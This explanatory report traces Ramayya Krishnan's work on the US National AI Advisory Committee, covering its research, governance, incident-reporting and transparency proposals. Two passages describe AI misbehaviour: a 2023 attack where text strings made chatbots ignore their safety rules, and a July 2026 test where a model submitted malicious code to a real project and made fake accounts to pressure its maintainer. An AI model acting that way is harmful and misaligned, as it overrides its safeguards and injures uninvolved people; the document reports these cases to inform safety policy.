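# Ramayya Krishnan on the US National AI Advisory Committee and its recommendations

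## The committee and Krishnan's place on it

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts who advise the President of the United States on artificial intelligence. Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, and the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) administers the committee. Between April 2022 and April 2025, its first members proposed how the government should govern AI, fund research, watch for harm and prepare workers. Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University was one of these members for all three years.

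Krishnan is a professor of management science and information systems who joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 1988. In 2009, after serving as interim dean, he became dean of Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy. In 2019 he founded the university's Block Center for Technology and Society, whose work includes responsible AI, educational technology and the future of the workforce. That year he was also president of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research and management science, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Appointed to National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Kirsten Martin succeeded him as dean on 1 July 2025, and he returned to the faculty, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*.

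### What Congress asked for

The section of the U.S. Code that established the committee, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists thirteen subjects for advice. Five concern how the National AI Initiative, the federal program that coordinates AI research and policy across agencies, is run: whether it has met its goals, whether it needs updating, how it divides its activities and money, whether its strategic plan is keeping the country in the lead, and how well officials manage it. Two more are the use of the Initiative's resources to improve government operations such as health care and disaster recovery, and whether the Initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security issues.

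The remaining six look beyond the program:

- American competitiveness, including how US investment in AI research compares internationally
- the state of the science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence
- the workforce, including training and the displacement of workers by technology
- cooperation with allies on research, standards and regulation
- accountability and legal rights
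- opportunities for different parts of the country, including urban, Tribal and rural communities

Congress also required a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, with its own members.

The committee's advice is not binding, and the statute does not require the White House to respond to it. The committee must report to the President and ten committees of Congress at least once every three years. Its first report was due by 1 January 2022, but the Commerce Department did not appoint any members until that April. Congress also exempted the committee from the rule under which federal advisory committees normally expire unless renewed.

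### Choosing the members

The call for nominations ran from 8 September to 25 October 2021. NAIAC (2023), the committee's year-one report, reports 487 valid nominations. Congress wanted members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories, with some geographic spread, and the Secretary had to consider suggestions from Congress, industry, the scientific community and law enforcement, among others. Candidates then went through a security check and a conflict-of-interest review. They had to disclose their finances and certify that they were neither registered lobbyists nor foreign agents.

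In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the committee's 27 members. They included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Anthropic, as well as several universities and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. One member, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to take a job in the Commerce Department, which left 26. Members serve for three years, and the Secretary may give them a second consecutive term. They receive travel expenses but no pay.

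Members are also special government employees, so federal ethics law applies to them. Anyone with a financial interest in a matter before the committee must stay out of the discussion and the vote, unless an exception or a waiver applies. Many members came from companies that build or sell AI, so the rule was likely to apply to some of them. In February 2024 Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from a vote on whether police agencies should have to report their use of common commercial AI products, though the minutes don't record why.

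### How a recommendation is made

The work starts in working groups, where a few members gather facts and write a draft. In the first year the groups took briefings from federal agencies, including the Departments of Labor, Justice and Health and Human Services, and the committee heard outside experts at public meetings. The public had also submitted 51 written comments by March 2023. The committee met rarely at first, but it sped up after the release of powerful generative AI systems, and in its second year it met in public nearly every month.

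A draft then goes before the full committee in an open meeting. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record this stage at the meeting of 22 February 2024. The drafts that day came from the law enforcement subcommittee rather than a working group, but the committee handled them in the same way. A presenter explained the text, and members questioned it and changed the wording during the discussion. One draft called for "external review" when an agency claimed that its use of an AI tool was too sensitive to report. Members changed this to "oversight" to make clear that the reviewers would come from inside government. David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at the University of California, San Diego, saw a conflict between two drafts, one requiring agencies to publish policies for all high-risk AI and the other letting them keep some uses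 secret. Members resolved it by asking agencies to write a policy for every high-risk tool but to publish only those for tools on their public inventories.

The chair, Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI, then called a roll-call vote on each of the four papers. Approval required a quorum and a majority. Most members approved "with edits", meaning the changes just discussed, and nobody voted against any of the papers. Krishnan, who attended online, approved the subcommittee's roadmap with edits and the first recommendation without edits. He was not present for the other two votes, according to the minutes.

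The adopted text goes to the President and Congress through the Secretary of Commerce. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations for the new* (2025), the committee's report to the incoming Trump administration was to go through NIST and the Secretary to the White House.

Besides recommendations, the committee issued findings, which set out what it had learned; proceedings, which record sessions with experts; and occasional statements. NIST's archive of the committee's work, *NAIAC* (2025), lists 19 papers containing recommendations and 14 "non-decisional" documents. The year-one report is in the second group, even though it proposes 24 specific actions.

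### Krishnan's working groups

The committee had five groups in its first year, and each member sat on two. Krishnan sat on Leadership in Research and Development and International Cooperation, and chaired neither. The research group, led by Llorens and Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, looked at how the United States could stay ahead in AI research and where public money should go over the long term. The international group looked at aligning policy and standards with allies and lowering barriers to trade. Keith Strier of NVIDIA chaired it after Baird left.

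The other three groups covered trustworthy AI, the workforce, and American competitiveness, which included how the government organizes its own AI work. Krishnan belonged to none of them, though their areas included two of the best-known subjects in the year-one report, the governance of AI and better data on the labor market.

The committee took its definition of "trustworthy AI" from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. It defines a trustworthy system as one that is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. The framework is meant for any organization that builds or uses AI, and it covers a system's whole life. It divides risk management into four functions: govern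 (set up policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). Because the framework is voluntary, much of the committee's advice was about getting agencies and companies to adopt it.

In June 2023 the committee reorganized. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* (2023) listed nine new focus areas:

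- AI futures, meaning how to keep innovation going in the next generation of systems
- the effects of AI on jobs and workers
- regulation, and what the executive branch can do by itself
- public engagement and education, with attention to inclusion
- the safety of generative AI and its successors
- rights-respecting AI
- international collaboration
- government procurement of AI
- AI and the economy

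NIST did not say which members would work on which areas. The committee's first yearly report came out before the change, and the second gives only the April 2024 line-up. Carnegie Mellon's announcements do not mention working groups. So these records do not show which of the nine areas Krishnan joined in 2023.

By April 2024 the nine had become five again. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Krishnan and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, as co-chairs of a group called AI Futures – Preparedness, Opportunities, and Competitiveness. The members were Danks, Llorens, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. Krishnan may well have been in the AI futures area since the previous summer, but that is a guess.

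The group had three subjects: AI for science, AI hardware development, and how to measure AI's effects on society and the economy. The third seems to be what remained of the separate area on AI and the economy. In February 2024 the group planned to publish findings and recommendations on AI and the economy within six months. It moved faster on science, organizing a panel at the February meeting with speakers from Google, Microsoft, NASA, Caltech and Carnegie Mellon. A second session followed in April, and in May the committee issued findings and recommendations on AI in science.

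### What can be attributed to Krishnan

A committee proposal can be linked to Krishnan in three different ways, and it is easy to give him too much credit.

Krishnan's own words, in an interview, an article or testimony, are the strongest link between him and the committee's recommendations. Committee rules required a member who mentioned the committee while speaking personally to add that the views were the member's own and not those of the committee, NIST or the Commerce Department. Krishnan's statement on his appointment is limited evidence of this kind because he proposed nothing specific. He said that he looked forward to helping the country "lead innovation in this space" and improve people's lives.

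A draft from one of his working groups is weaker evidence, because the list of members shows only that Krishnan was in the group, not that he wrote or even liked a particular sentence. As co-chair of AI Futures, he had more responsibility for the group's work than he had in the first year as one of nine or ten members.

The committee's members described the text of their year-one report as "the consensus of the full Committee", but warned that it did not necessarily represent each member's complete opinion. In a separate section of the report, four members called for a rights-based approach to AI. Members could therefore disagree with parts of a paper the committee adopted, so its adoption is weak evidence of what Krishnan himself thought. A recorded vote is somewhat better evidence because it at least ties him to a particular text.

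In the autumn of 2023, the working group on rights-respecting AI issued a paper under its own name on applying the AI RMF in a way that protects civil rights, and the full committee then adopted a recommendation with the same title. A member of that group had a hand in both papers, while other committee members can be tied only to the recommendation, through the committee's approval.

### The committee since 2025

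NAIAC (2025), the last major paper of the first members' term, offered the Trump administration proposals in ten areas, from the workforce and education to AI governance and law enforcement. In the draft, dated 22 January 2025, the members tied their advice to Trump's earlier orders on AI and asked for meetings with his officials. They wrongly wrote that Trump had signed the committee's founding act on 20 December 2019; the U.S. Code dates it to 1 January 2021. The committee approved the draft on 28 January, as MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* reported. It was unclear from the start how the paper would be received. Matt Bracken of FedScoop noticed that links on the committee's web page, including the one to the members' biographies, now led to the White House home page.

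Krishnan's term ended in April 2025, as did those of all the other 2022 members still serving. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), an archived copy of the official page, lists later end dates for only four people on the main committee: Aneesh Chopra, Beth Cobert, Angie Cooper and Christopher Howard, who joined in September 2024 and whose terms run to September 2027.

The committee still formally exists, but there is little sign of activity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, listed it in September 2025 among ten executive branch groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI, and noted that the Commerce Department must appoint its members. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings. NIST is still taking nominations and says members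 may be asked for advice on subjects in America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy issued in July 2025.

The Secretary of Commerce could have given Krishnan a second term. None of these public records shows a reappointment, but they do not rule one out, because NIST now releases the committee's membership list only on request.

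## The year-one report of May 2023

The committee's first report to President Biden is dated May 2023 but was announced on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023). NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) sets out 14 objectives under four themes, with 24 recommended actions attached to them. Ten actions concern trustworthy AI, six the workforce, five international cooperation, and three research and development. Eight of the actions fall in the fields of Krishnan's two working groups, research and international cooperation, but the chapters have no named authors.

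Krishnan wrote nothing in the report under his own name. An addendum called "Committee Member Perspectives" contains personal statements by ten members, but not by him. His name appears only in the lists of members and working groups and above a short biography.

### The AI Research and Innovation Observatory

The members credited several of their larger proposals to earlier commissions but cited no precedent for the AI Research and Innovation Observatory (AIRIO), a proposed federal body that would measure progress in AI and report on it to government.

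The members thought officials were making decisions about AI research with poor information. The government had no center that measured progress, found gaps in the technology and its use, and quickly shared the results. Data were especially scarce on federal spending on AI research, the use of AI inside government, the size and maturity of federally funded research fields, the priorities of individual agencies, and the environmental impact of AI. Part of the problem was that agencies don't usually report work as AI when AI isn't the grant's main purpose. A climate science grant, for example, may pay for a good deal of AI work. Agencies also had no common labels, which made their figures hard to compare.

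AIRIO would have had three functions: measure, analyze and inform. Its staff would have measured federal activity by recommending standard labels for AI projects and helping agencies apply them to programs and budgets. They would also have followed research in companies, universities and other countries.

The analysis would have combined these data to find subjects with a growing effect on society and subjects that researchers were neglecting. AIRIO was also to work out which kinds of support speed up a neglected field, and to keep a library of what had worked and where. The members wanted "sandboxes" for this, test environments where researchers could try an innovation on real or simulated data under different regulations.

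AIRIO would have held briefings for officials and published its findings at least once every three years, preferably more often. The members suggested housing it at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, or inside a proposed national research resource, but they were open to other options.

They gave no worked example, but a hypothetical one shows the idea. By 2023 the NSF had set up 18 AI research institutes. Suppose it had money for one more and had to choose between software that reads medical scans and the study of how doctors use such software. The NSF would have struggled to add up what the government already spent on either subject, since many of the grants would count as medicine. AIRIO could have labeled and totaled those grants, then compared them with private and foreign research. If companies were spending heavily on the software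 while hardly anyone studied its use in hospitals, the NSF would have had a good reason to fund the study of its use. The library might also have shown that a shared dataset would help the field more than an institute, at a lower cost.

The plan was weaker because the members proposed no budget or staff for AIRIO, and no power to make agencies report. Their appendix suggests that the lack of this power mattered. A 2020 executive order had told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but 13 of the 23 large agencies known to have significant uses had not done so. Agencies might also have ignored an observatory that could only help and advise them. The members acknowledged that others already published surveys of the field, such as Stanford University's AI Index, but argued that a federal version would have more authority and a broader view.

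Jack Clark of Anthropic, who served in the research group with Krishnan, came closest to making a personal argument for AIRIO. "You can't manage what you can't measure," he wrote in his statement. He described how AI developers turn a vague worry about a model into a number they can track, and he wanted policymakers to be able to do the same for AI as a whole.

### Sociotechnical research and shared computing

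In the research chapter, the members also called for more money for sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it. Besides testing how accurately a hiring program ranks candidates, for example, researchers might follow recruiters at work, interview rejected applicants, and ask whether the employer needed the program at all. The members argued that nobody can predict a system's effects from its technical properties alone, and that developers who ignore its setting risk building systems that fail in use or repeat past discrimination.

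The committee proposed dividing the work among three bodies. The NSF would fund new methods and open its programs to community organizations as well as universities. The National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI work, would support research that connects findings to policy, including research on civil rights and new kinds of harm, up to existential risks. NIST would turn the results into repeatable tests and standards.

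The members asked for "broad, substantial investments" but named no sum, which would have been hard to calculate. Experts had told the committee in October 2022 that the government had no system for identifying sociotechnical research in its AI funding, so nobody knew how much it was already spending on such research. AIRIO was supposed to gather this kind of information.

The remaining research proposal was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers who can't afford their own. A separate federal task force had published a plan for it in January 2023, and the committee asked the White House to work with Congress to carry it out. The members argued that students, nonprofits, startups, small businesses, and local and tribal agencies could no longer afford to take part in serious AI research.

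The members also warned against giving industry more power in the process. They thought the resource would fail if it depended on only a few suppliers of data and computing, and they backed the task force's plan to spread the work among several suppliers and rotate them. This position is striking because the committee had members from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, all obvious candidates to supply such a resource. The members were also concerned about privacy, because many of the most useful datasets contain personal or confidential information.

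### International proposals

Krishnan's other group dealt with international cooperation. It proposed, among other things, spreading NIST's risk framework, the AI RMF, to other countries. NIST and the State Department would translate it, run workshops at international institutions, and give foreign governments technical help. NIST had already done this with its Cybersecurity Framework. The members expected American companies to find other governments' rules easier to follow if those rules were built around similar ideas about risk.

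The most detailed proposal was for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which the National Security Commission on AI and Stanford University had suggested earlier. The NSF would lead it, with the State Department handling diplomacy and the Department of Energy advising on research. The institute would have at least one physical center in the United States and a network of laboratories and universities abroad. The members named nine founding allies, including Australia and the United Kingdom, and wanted a way for poorer countries to join. They estimated that it would cost at least $60 million over five years. They thought the NSF could start without a new law but still wanted Congress to pass one.

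The climate proposal was much less detailed, with no suggested partners, budget or timetable. Existing climate models work well for the whole planet but poorly for a particular place, which makes them less useful to the governments that have to act. The members hoped that "digital twins", detailed simulations of the Earth, would help, and they noted that large AI systems use a lot of electricity and water. They recommended that the State Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) form a coalition of countries to work on both problems.

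The group's chapter also includes a request for more money for the State Department's new technology offices, mainly to hire and train staff.

### Governance proposals from other groups

Most of the report's advice on governance came from outside Krishnan's groups. Committee members wanted an executive order directing at least three agencies to try out the AI RMF and report on their experience within a year. The White House would then decide whether to extend it. They also suggested using federal purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding to encourage companies to adopt the framework.

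Several proposals concerned who would lead the government's work on AI. The National AI Initiative Office had had no director since August 2022 and for most of its existence had three full-time staff, all on loan. The members asked for a director and at least six permanent staff. They also wanted each agency to have a senior official responsible for promoting AI, managing its risks and overseeing purchases. This could be a new chief AI officer or an existing technology chief with more authority. A Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government would sit above these officials, and an Emerging Technology Council, possibly led by the Vice President, would coordinate policy on civil rights, the economy and national security.

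The members also asked for at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved, supporting a request the department had already made. The department had one attorney in the program and wanted to add 24 employees, 15 of them attorneys. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) reported that Congress had funded 16 attorney positions for fiscal year 2023. But the existing attorney and the 15 requested also add up to 16, so the figure may describe the request rather than what Congress had approved.

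### The rights-based statement and the committee's reply

Four members thought the report did not go far enough: Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan of the AI risk company Vera, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, and the law professor Frank Pasquale. They had wanted the committee to base all its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House published in October 2022. The report refers to the Blueprint, but they called this "insufficient".

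The joint statement by Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns". They asked Congress for new laws, starting with basic data privacy, and for public-interest audits of AI systems with ways to repair harm. They also wanted protection for workers whose employers use software to hire, monitor and fire them, and more public debate about the disagreements within the committee. Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, a copy of the statement from the public draft, carries a disclaimer that these are individual views and not the committee's. Krishnan had worked with all four, with Haven and O'Sullivan in the research group and with Ballantyne and Pasquale in the international one. He did not sign the statement, but neither did 21 other members, so little can be inferred about his views from that.

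The same four then formed the working group on rights-respecting AI and made a narrower argument in September 2023. In *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) pointed out that NIST had deliberately not set a "risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organization should accept, so an agency using the framework has to choose its own. NIST also advised organizations to stop using a system whose risks are unacceptable. The four argued that the government must protect civil rights when it decides which risks are unacceptable.

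The full committee accepted this in October. NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) makes three recommendations. Agencies should set their risk tolerance to protect civil rights, and not use AI where even the best available technology is too risky. They should define algorithmic discrimination in their own field, with examples. Regulators should have the technical staff to investigate it, perhaps in a specialized office like the one the Federal Trade Commission had just opened.

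This only partly answered the four members. The October paper would affect companies through the enforcement of existing civil rights law, but it does not recommend a privacy law, public-interest audits or new protections for workers. Its first recommendation begins by ruling out any use of AI that violates civil rights, but the explanation beneath it is softer, referring to agencies using the best available technology to "minimize the risk" of violations.

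### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed his main order on AI, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The following May, NAIAC published a list called "Adoptions to Date", which paired nine positions from the year-one report with actions in the order. Some pairs are much closer than others:

| Year-one position | Action in the order, as the committee described it | Match |
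|---|---|---|
| A senior AI official in every agency | Each agency must designate a chief AI officer | Close |
| The NAIRR | A pilot program | Close |
| An Emerging Technology Council | A White House council for AI only | Partial |
| A trial of the AI RMF in at least three agencies | A range of agencies to adopt the framework | Partial; no mention of a trial |
| Easier immigration for technology workers | Homeland Security to review and modernize some visa routes | Partial |
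| A rights-based approach (four members) | Policy to respect civil rights and workers' rights | Partial |
| Training for federal workers, including a new academy | Officials to identify talent needs and faster hiring routes | Loose |
| Wider alliances and a multilateral research institute | State Department to lead work on an international framework | Loose |
| A climate coalition under NOAA and the State Department | Energy Department to expand AI partnerships, partly for climate risks | Loose |

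Even a close match does not show that the advice caused the action. The NAIRR is the clearest case, because Biden's order describes the pilot as consistent with the recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force, whose plan the committee was also following. The committee is more likely to have influenced the order's provisions on chief AI officers, whose duties closely resemble those it had proposed five months earlier. But White House officials had also briefed the working groups during the first year, so the ideas could have come from either side. A citation would be stronger evidence, and the committee did report one, in a Senate bill called the Future of AI Innovation Act.

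The list also credits the committee generously in other ways. The committee quoted the order for every other item but gave no quotation for its claim about the AI RMF. In a one-page summary of its work, NAIAC then changed "a range of" agencies to adoption "across federal agencies". The entry on rights appears under the heading "NAIAC action", although the four members had spoken only for themselves. The one-page summary omits that entry.

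Both lists omit AIRIO and sociotechnical research, so the NAIRR is the only one of the research group's three proposals that the committee counted as adopted. They also omit the Chief Responsible AI Officer and the extra money for civil rights enforcement. The international proposals appear, but the committee did not claim that anyone had created the research institute or the climate coalition, and there is no sign that the government created either one later.

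### After the revocation

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, according to the Wikipedia article *Executive Order 14110*. Three days later, Trump (2025) signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It called for a new AI action plan and required the White House to revise the budget office's guidance to agencies, Government Technology reported.

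The chief AI officer posts remained after this change. In new guidance issued in April 2025 (memorandum M-25-21), the budget office told agencies to keep or appoint a chief AI officer. The posts no longer depend on Biden's order, though it is less clear how many agencies still fill them in 2026.

The NAIRR also outlasted the order. CDO Magazine (2025) reported in September that the pilot, which began in 2024, had given more than 400 research teams access to computing, data and models. The NSF was then seeking an organization to run an operations center, which was meant to turn the pilot into a lasting national program. An undated OECD entry already describes the NAIRR as national infrastructure, perhaps prematurely, since the NSF was still looking for someone to run it in late 2025.

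No order created AIRIO, and it had no budget. NIST's archive of the committee's papers up to January 2025 lists no later title about an observatory, and no federal body named AIRIO seems to exist in 2026.

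## Proposals on AI safety, incidents and transparency

Krishnan's own views on safety are easier to trace than his views on research. In 2023 he wrote an opinion article and testified to the Senate, and by October the committee had adopted one of his ideas as a recommendation. He had a small role in some of the committee's other safety papers, and his role in the rest is unknown.

### A response team for AI

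In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, responded by creating the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center run by Carnegie Mellon. CERT collected reports of security flaws, warned the people affected and advised them what to do. Other countries later set up their own teams.

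In *Back to the future*, published by The Hill on 5 July, Krishnan and Hebert (2023) proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) modeled on CERT. Martial Hebert was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. The two deans wanted ALRT to catalog AI incidents, share best practices and test products. Products that passed could carry a voluntary seal of approval, like the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical goods.

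Krishnan repeated the proposal in the Senate in September, and the committee adopted its own version in October. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) doesn't name its drafters, but it clearly draws on Krishnan's work. It uses the name ALRT and lists the article as further reading. Its list of the team's capabilities closely follows his testimony, including the aim to "combine open, restricted, and classified work". Krishnan may have based that part of his testimony on a committee draft, but the article came before both.

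The committee thought existing safety efforts were too scattered. Private groups ran incident databases, hackers had tested chatbots at a conference, and companies had made voluntary promises, but no institution connected the companies that sell AI with those that deploy it and the people who use it. One of the committee's examples was an attack published that July, in which researchers found strings of text that made many different chatbots ignore their safety rules, a problem that no single company could solve for the others.

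ALRT would have had six core activities:

- keeping an up-to-date list of AI alerts, incidents and risks, from deepfakes and data leaks to threats to financial markets
- helping developers rank the risks of their systems and test them
- working with companies, standards bodies and civil society on common standards
- helping to design AI safety training for federal employees
- identifying the most important research on security, privacy and wider social risks
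- working with other countries, when directed to

The proposal no longer included a seal of approval, so ALRT would have helped developers test their systems without certifying the results. The Commerce Department would have led a group of sponsoring agencies, and an existing federally funded research center would have hosted the team. The committee preferred this kind of host because it could handle both company secrets and classified work. It could also start quickly; CERT had started within several months.

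The plan had no budget, and ALRT would have had no power to make companies report anything. The comparison with CERT is also limited, because a company can usually fix a software flaw with an update, but a model's bad behavior may be hard to reproduce and may persist after more training. Krishnan's employer, Carnegie Mellon, also stood to gain. The committee did not choose a host for ALRT, but the university's Software Engineering Institute was an obvious candidate.

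The government does not seem to have created ALRT, but Carnegie Mellon has built parts of it. In late 2023 its Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team, which deals with security flaws in AI systems. In September 2024 NIST awarded the university $6 million for a joint research center on measuring and testing AI. Neither has ALRT's broad remit or its role in coordinating federal agencies.

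### ALRT and the July 2026 test incident

An incident in July 2026 is the kind that ALRT might have handled. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent when the institute replayed the scenario.

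Several US bodies now do parts of ALRT's job, mainly the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

| ALRT activity | What it could have done in this case | Closest US body now |
|---|---|---|
| List of alerts | Record the event and warn other software projects | None for AI in general; CISA and CERT for security flaws |
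| Testing | Help developers run the same scenario safely on other models | CAISI, by agreement with developers |
| Standards | Agree on when a test may use the open internet | NIST, including CAISI |
| Training | Teach the case to federal staff who use AI agents | General Services Administration, for general AI courses |
| Research | Find out why knowing the target was real made no difference | National Science Foundation and DARPA as funders; the White House science office for priorities |
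| International work | Get the details from the UK and pass them to other allies | CAISI |

The biggest gap is the list of alerts. An American maintainer who faced the same behavior could contact the AI company, CISA or CERT, but none of them is responsible for the whole problem.

### Adverse event reporting

In November 2023, NAIAC recommended a pilot system through which developers, deployers and users could report harm caused by AI after its release, according to the committee's year-two report. The committee argued that the government understood the risks of advanced models too poorly to regulate them well.

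The idea of reporting AI incidents comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors report the side effects of drugs already on the market. Trials can miss a rare reaction that becomes obvious once reports arrive from many hospitals. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that tests before release will also miss some of AI's risks, because many depend on how people use a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that reports can show whether safety measures work and help insurers estimate risks.

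Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who served on the committee, co-wrote *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. This suggests that he had a strong interest in the proposal, though it doesn't prove that he drafted it. Krishnan had asked for a catalog of AI incidents, a similar idea, but nothing links him to the paper.

The pilot would have missed the July 2026 incident, which happened during a test and did no harm. A broader definition of an incident would help capture such cases. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes there is no agreed definition of an AI safety incident, and proposes a reporting hub that would also cover "hazards", meaning situations likely to cause harm.

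Companies may also have little reason to report their own failures. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, favors combining voluntary and mandatory reports, and suggests a safety board to investigate the causes of serious incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and lead the government to collect unnecessary information. The cost to the government need not be large. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the government could start with a small system and expand it without creating a new agency.

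There is no sign that the government ran the pilot. Bloomberg Government reported that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan supports adding AI to existing incident response plans, but a response plan does not by itself collect reports from the public. California went further that year with a law requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. CSET had warned that relying on state programs would probably produce inconsistent data.

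### Krishnan's Senate testimony

Krishnan testified on 12 September 2023 before a Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by John Hickenlooper. Hendrix (2023), in *Senate Hearing on The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, recorded that Victoria Espinel, another member of the National AI Advisory Committee, appeared for the software trade group she runs. In his written statement, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Krishnan (2023) mentions his membership of the advisory committee but says he was speaking "in my own capacity".

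Krishnan's main complaint was that the leading vendors would not disclose where their training data came from or how they had trained their models to avoid harmful answers. He thought this secrecy threatened privacy and security, left creators unpaid for their work, and made biased or unreliable systems harder to spot. He was most concerned about these failures in high-stakes uses such as health care, hiring and criminal justice.

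Krishnan first asked Congress to make every federal agency use the AI RMF, NIST's risk framework, when designing, buying or running AI. This went well beyond the committee's first-year proposal for a trial in at least three agencies. He expected government use to encourage responsible AI in the rest of society.

Krishnan also wanted to require developers of all generative models, open or closed, to label output with a watermark and a record of its origin, and to supply a tool that detects the label. He was concerned about students handing in AI-written work and about deepfakes that harm artists or democracy. He added that developers train models on text from the internet, so they too need to know which of it is AI-generated. He acknowledged that labeling text was still difficult. Open models are another problem, because people who run one on their own computers can often remove the labeling.

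In the most detailed part of the testimony, Krishnan proposed that developers of high-stakes systems document the sources of their data, their rights to use it and their checks for bias. They would also let data owners opt out, even after collection. He compared the documentation to "nutrition labels", but wanted an outside auditor to be able to verify it, as with a company's accounts.

The finished system would need a separate validation report. NIST would develop standards for describing a system's intended use and measuring its reliability, and an auditor would apply them before deployment. A hospital buying software to detect strokes, for example, could then see how often the software missed a stroke and which patients it had been tested on. But many of the necessary standards did not exist yet, so an audit requirement could not have worked immediately.

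His last request was for ALRT, because even careful audits would miss some failures.

### Data transparency

In February 2024, the committee asked four experts what minimum standards of transparency model creators should meet for training data. NAIAC's *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), published that May, records their answers. Krishnan attended that day's meeting online, but he is not among the six members listed as contributors, all of whom came from the working group on safety, trust and rights.

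The speakers agreed that buyers need to know what data a model was trained on, but there was no shared definition of transparency. Jon Iwata of the Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, presented eight standards on matters such as a dataset's source, legal rights, age and intended use. Jeffery Smith of the Department of Health and Human Services described a new federal rule on algorithms in health software, which gives clinicians basic information about the tools they use.

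Patient privacy and companies' fear of losing trade secrets made it hard to decide how much to disclose. Meghan Dierks of the health data company Komodo Health explained that data need enough context to be useful, but too much can reveal who a patient is. Smith thought a minimum standard could avoid the loss of trade secrets. He said the government was not asking companies to give away the store, only "where the store is located".

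Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face argued in its *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* that developers should at least disclose which data sources went into each dataset used to build a system. He thought this was necessary for other rules to work, but not enough to make companies fully accountable.

Later research has questioned the comparison with nutrition labels, which both Krishnan and Smith used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosure rules often do not require the information needed to meet their goals, if they state any goals at all. For instance, one short label may not help either an illustrator who wants to be paid and needs to know whether a dataset contains her drawings, or a hospital that needs to know which patients the dataset represents.

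The proceedings contain no requests for government action. NIST classes them as "non-decisional", and its archive lists no later committee recommendation on the transparency of training data.

### The AI Safety Institute

NIST launched the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop ways of testing AI. NAIAC published its advice on the institute a month later in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper names no drafters. Its advice fits well with Krishnan's call for NIST standards, but that is weak evidence that he helped write it.

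The main problem was money. Biden's executive order had given the institute urgent work, and NIST was setting up a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to help. The committee wanted the institute to have enough computing power, money for outside grants, and full-time researchers so that volunteers would not be the only people leading sensitive research.

It did not say how much this should cost, but it drew comparisons with well-funded institutions. Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute, and the National Center for Atmospheric Research had a budget of about $100 million. In January 2025 NAIAC put the American institute's budget at about $10 million.

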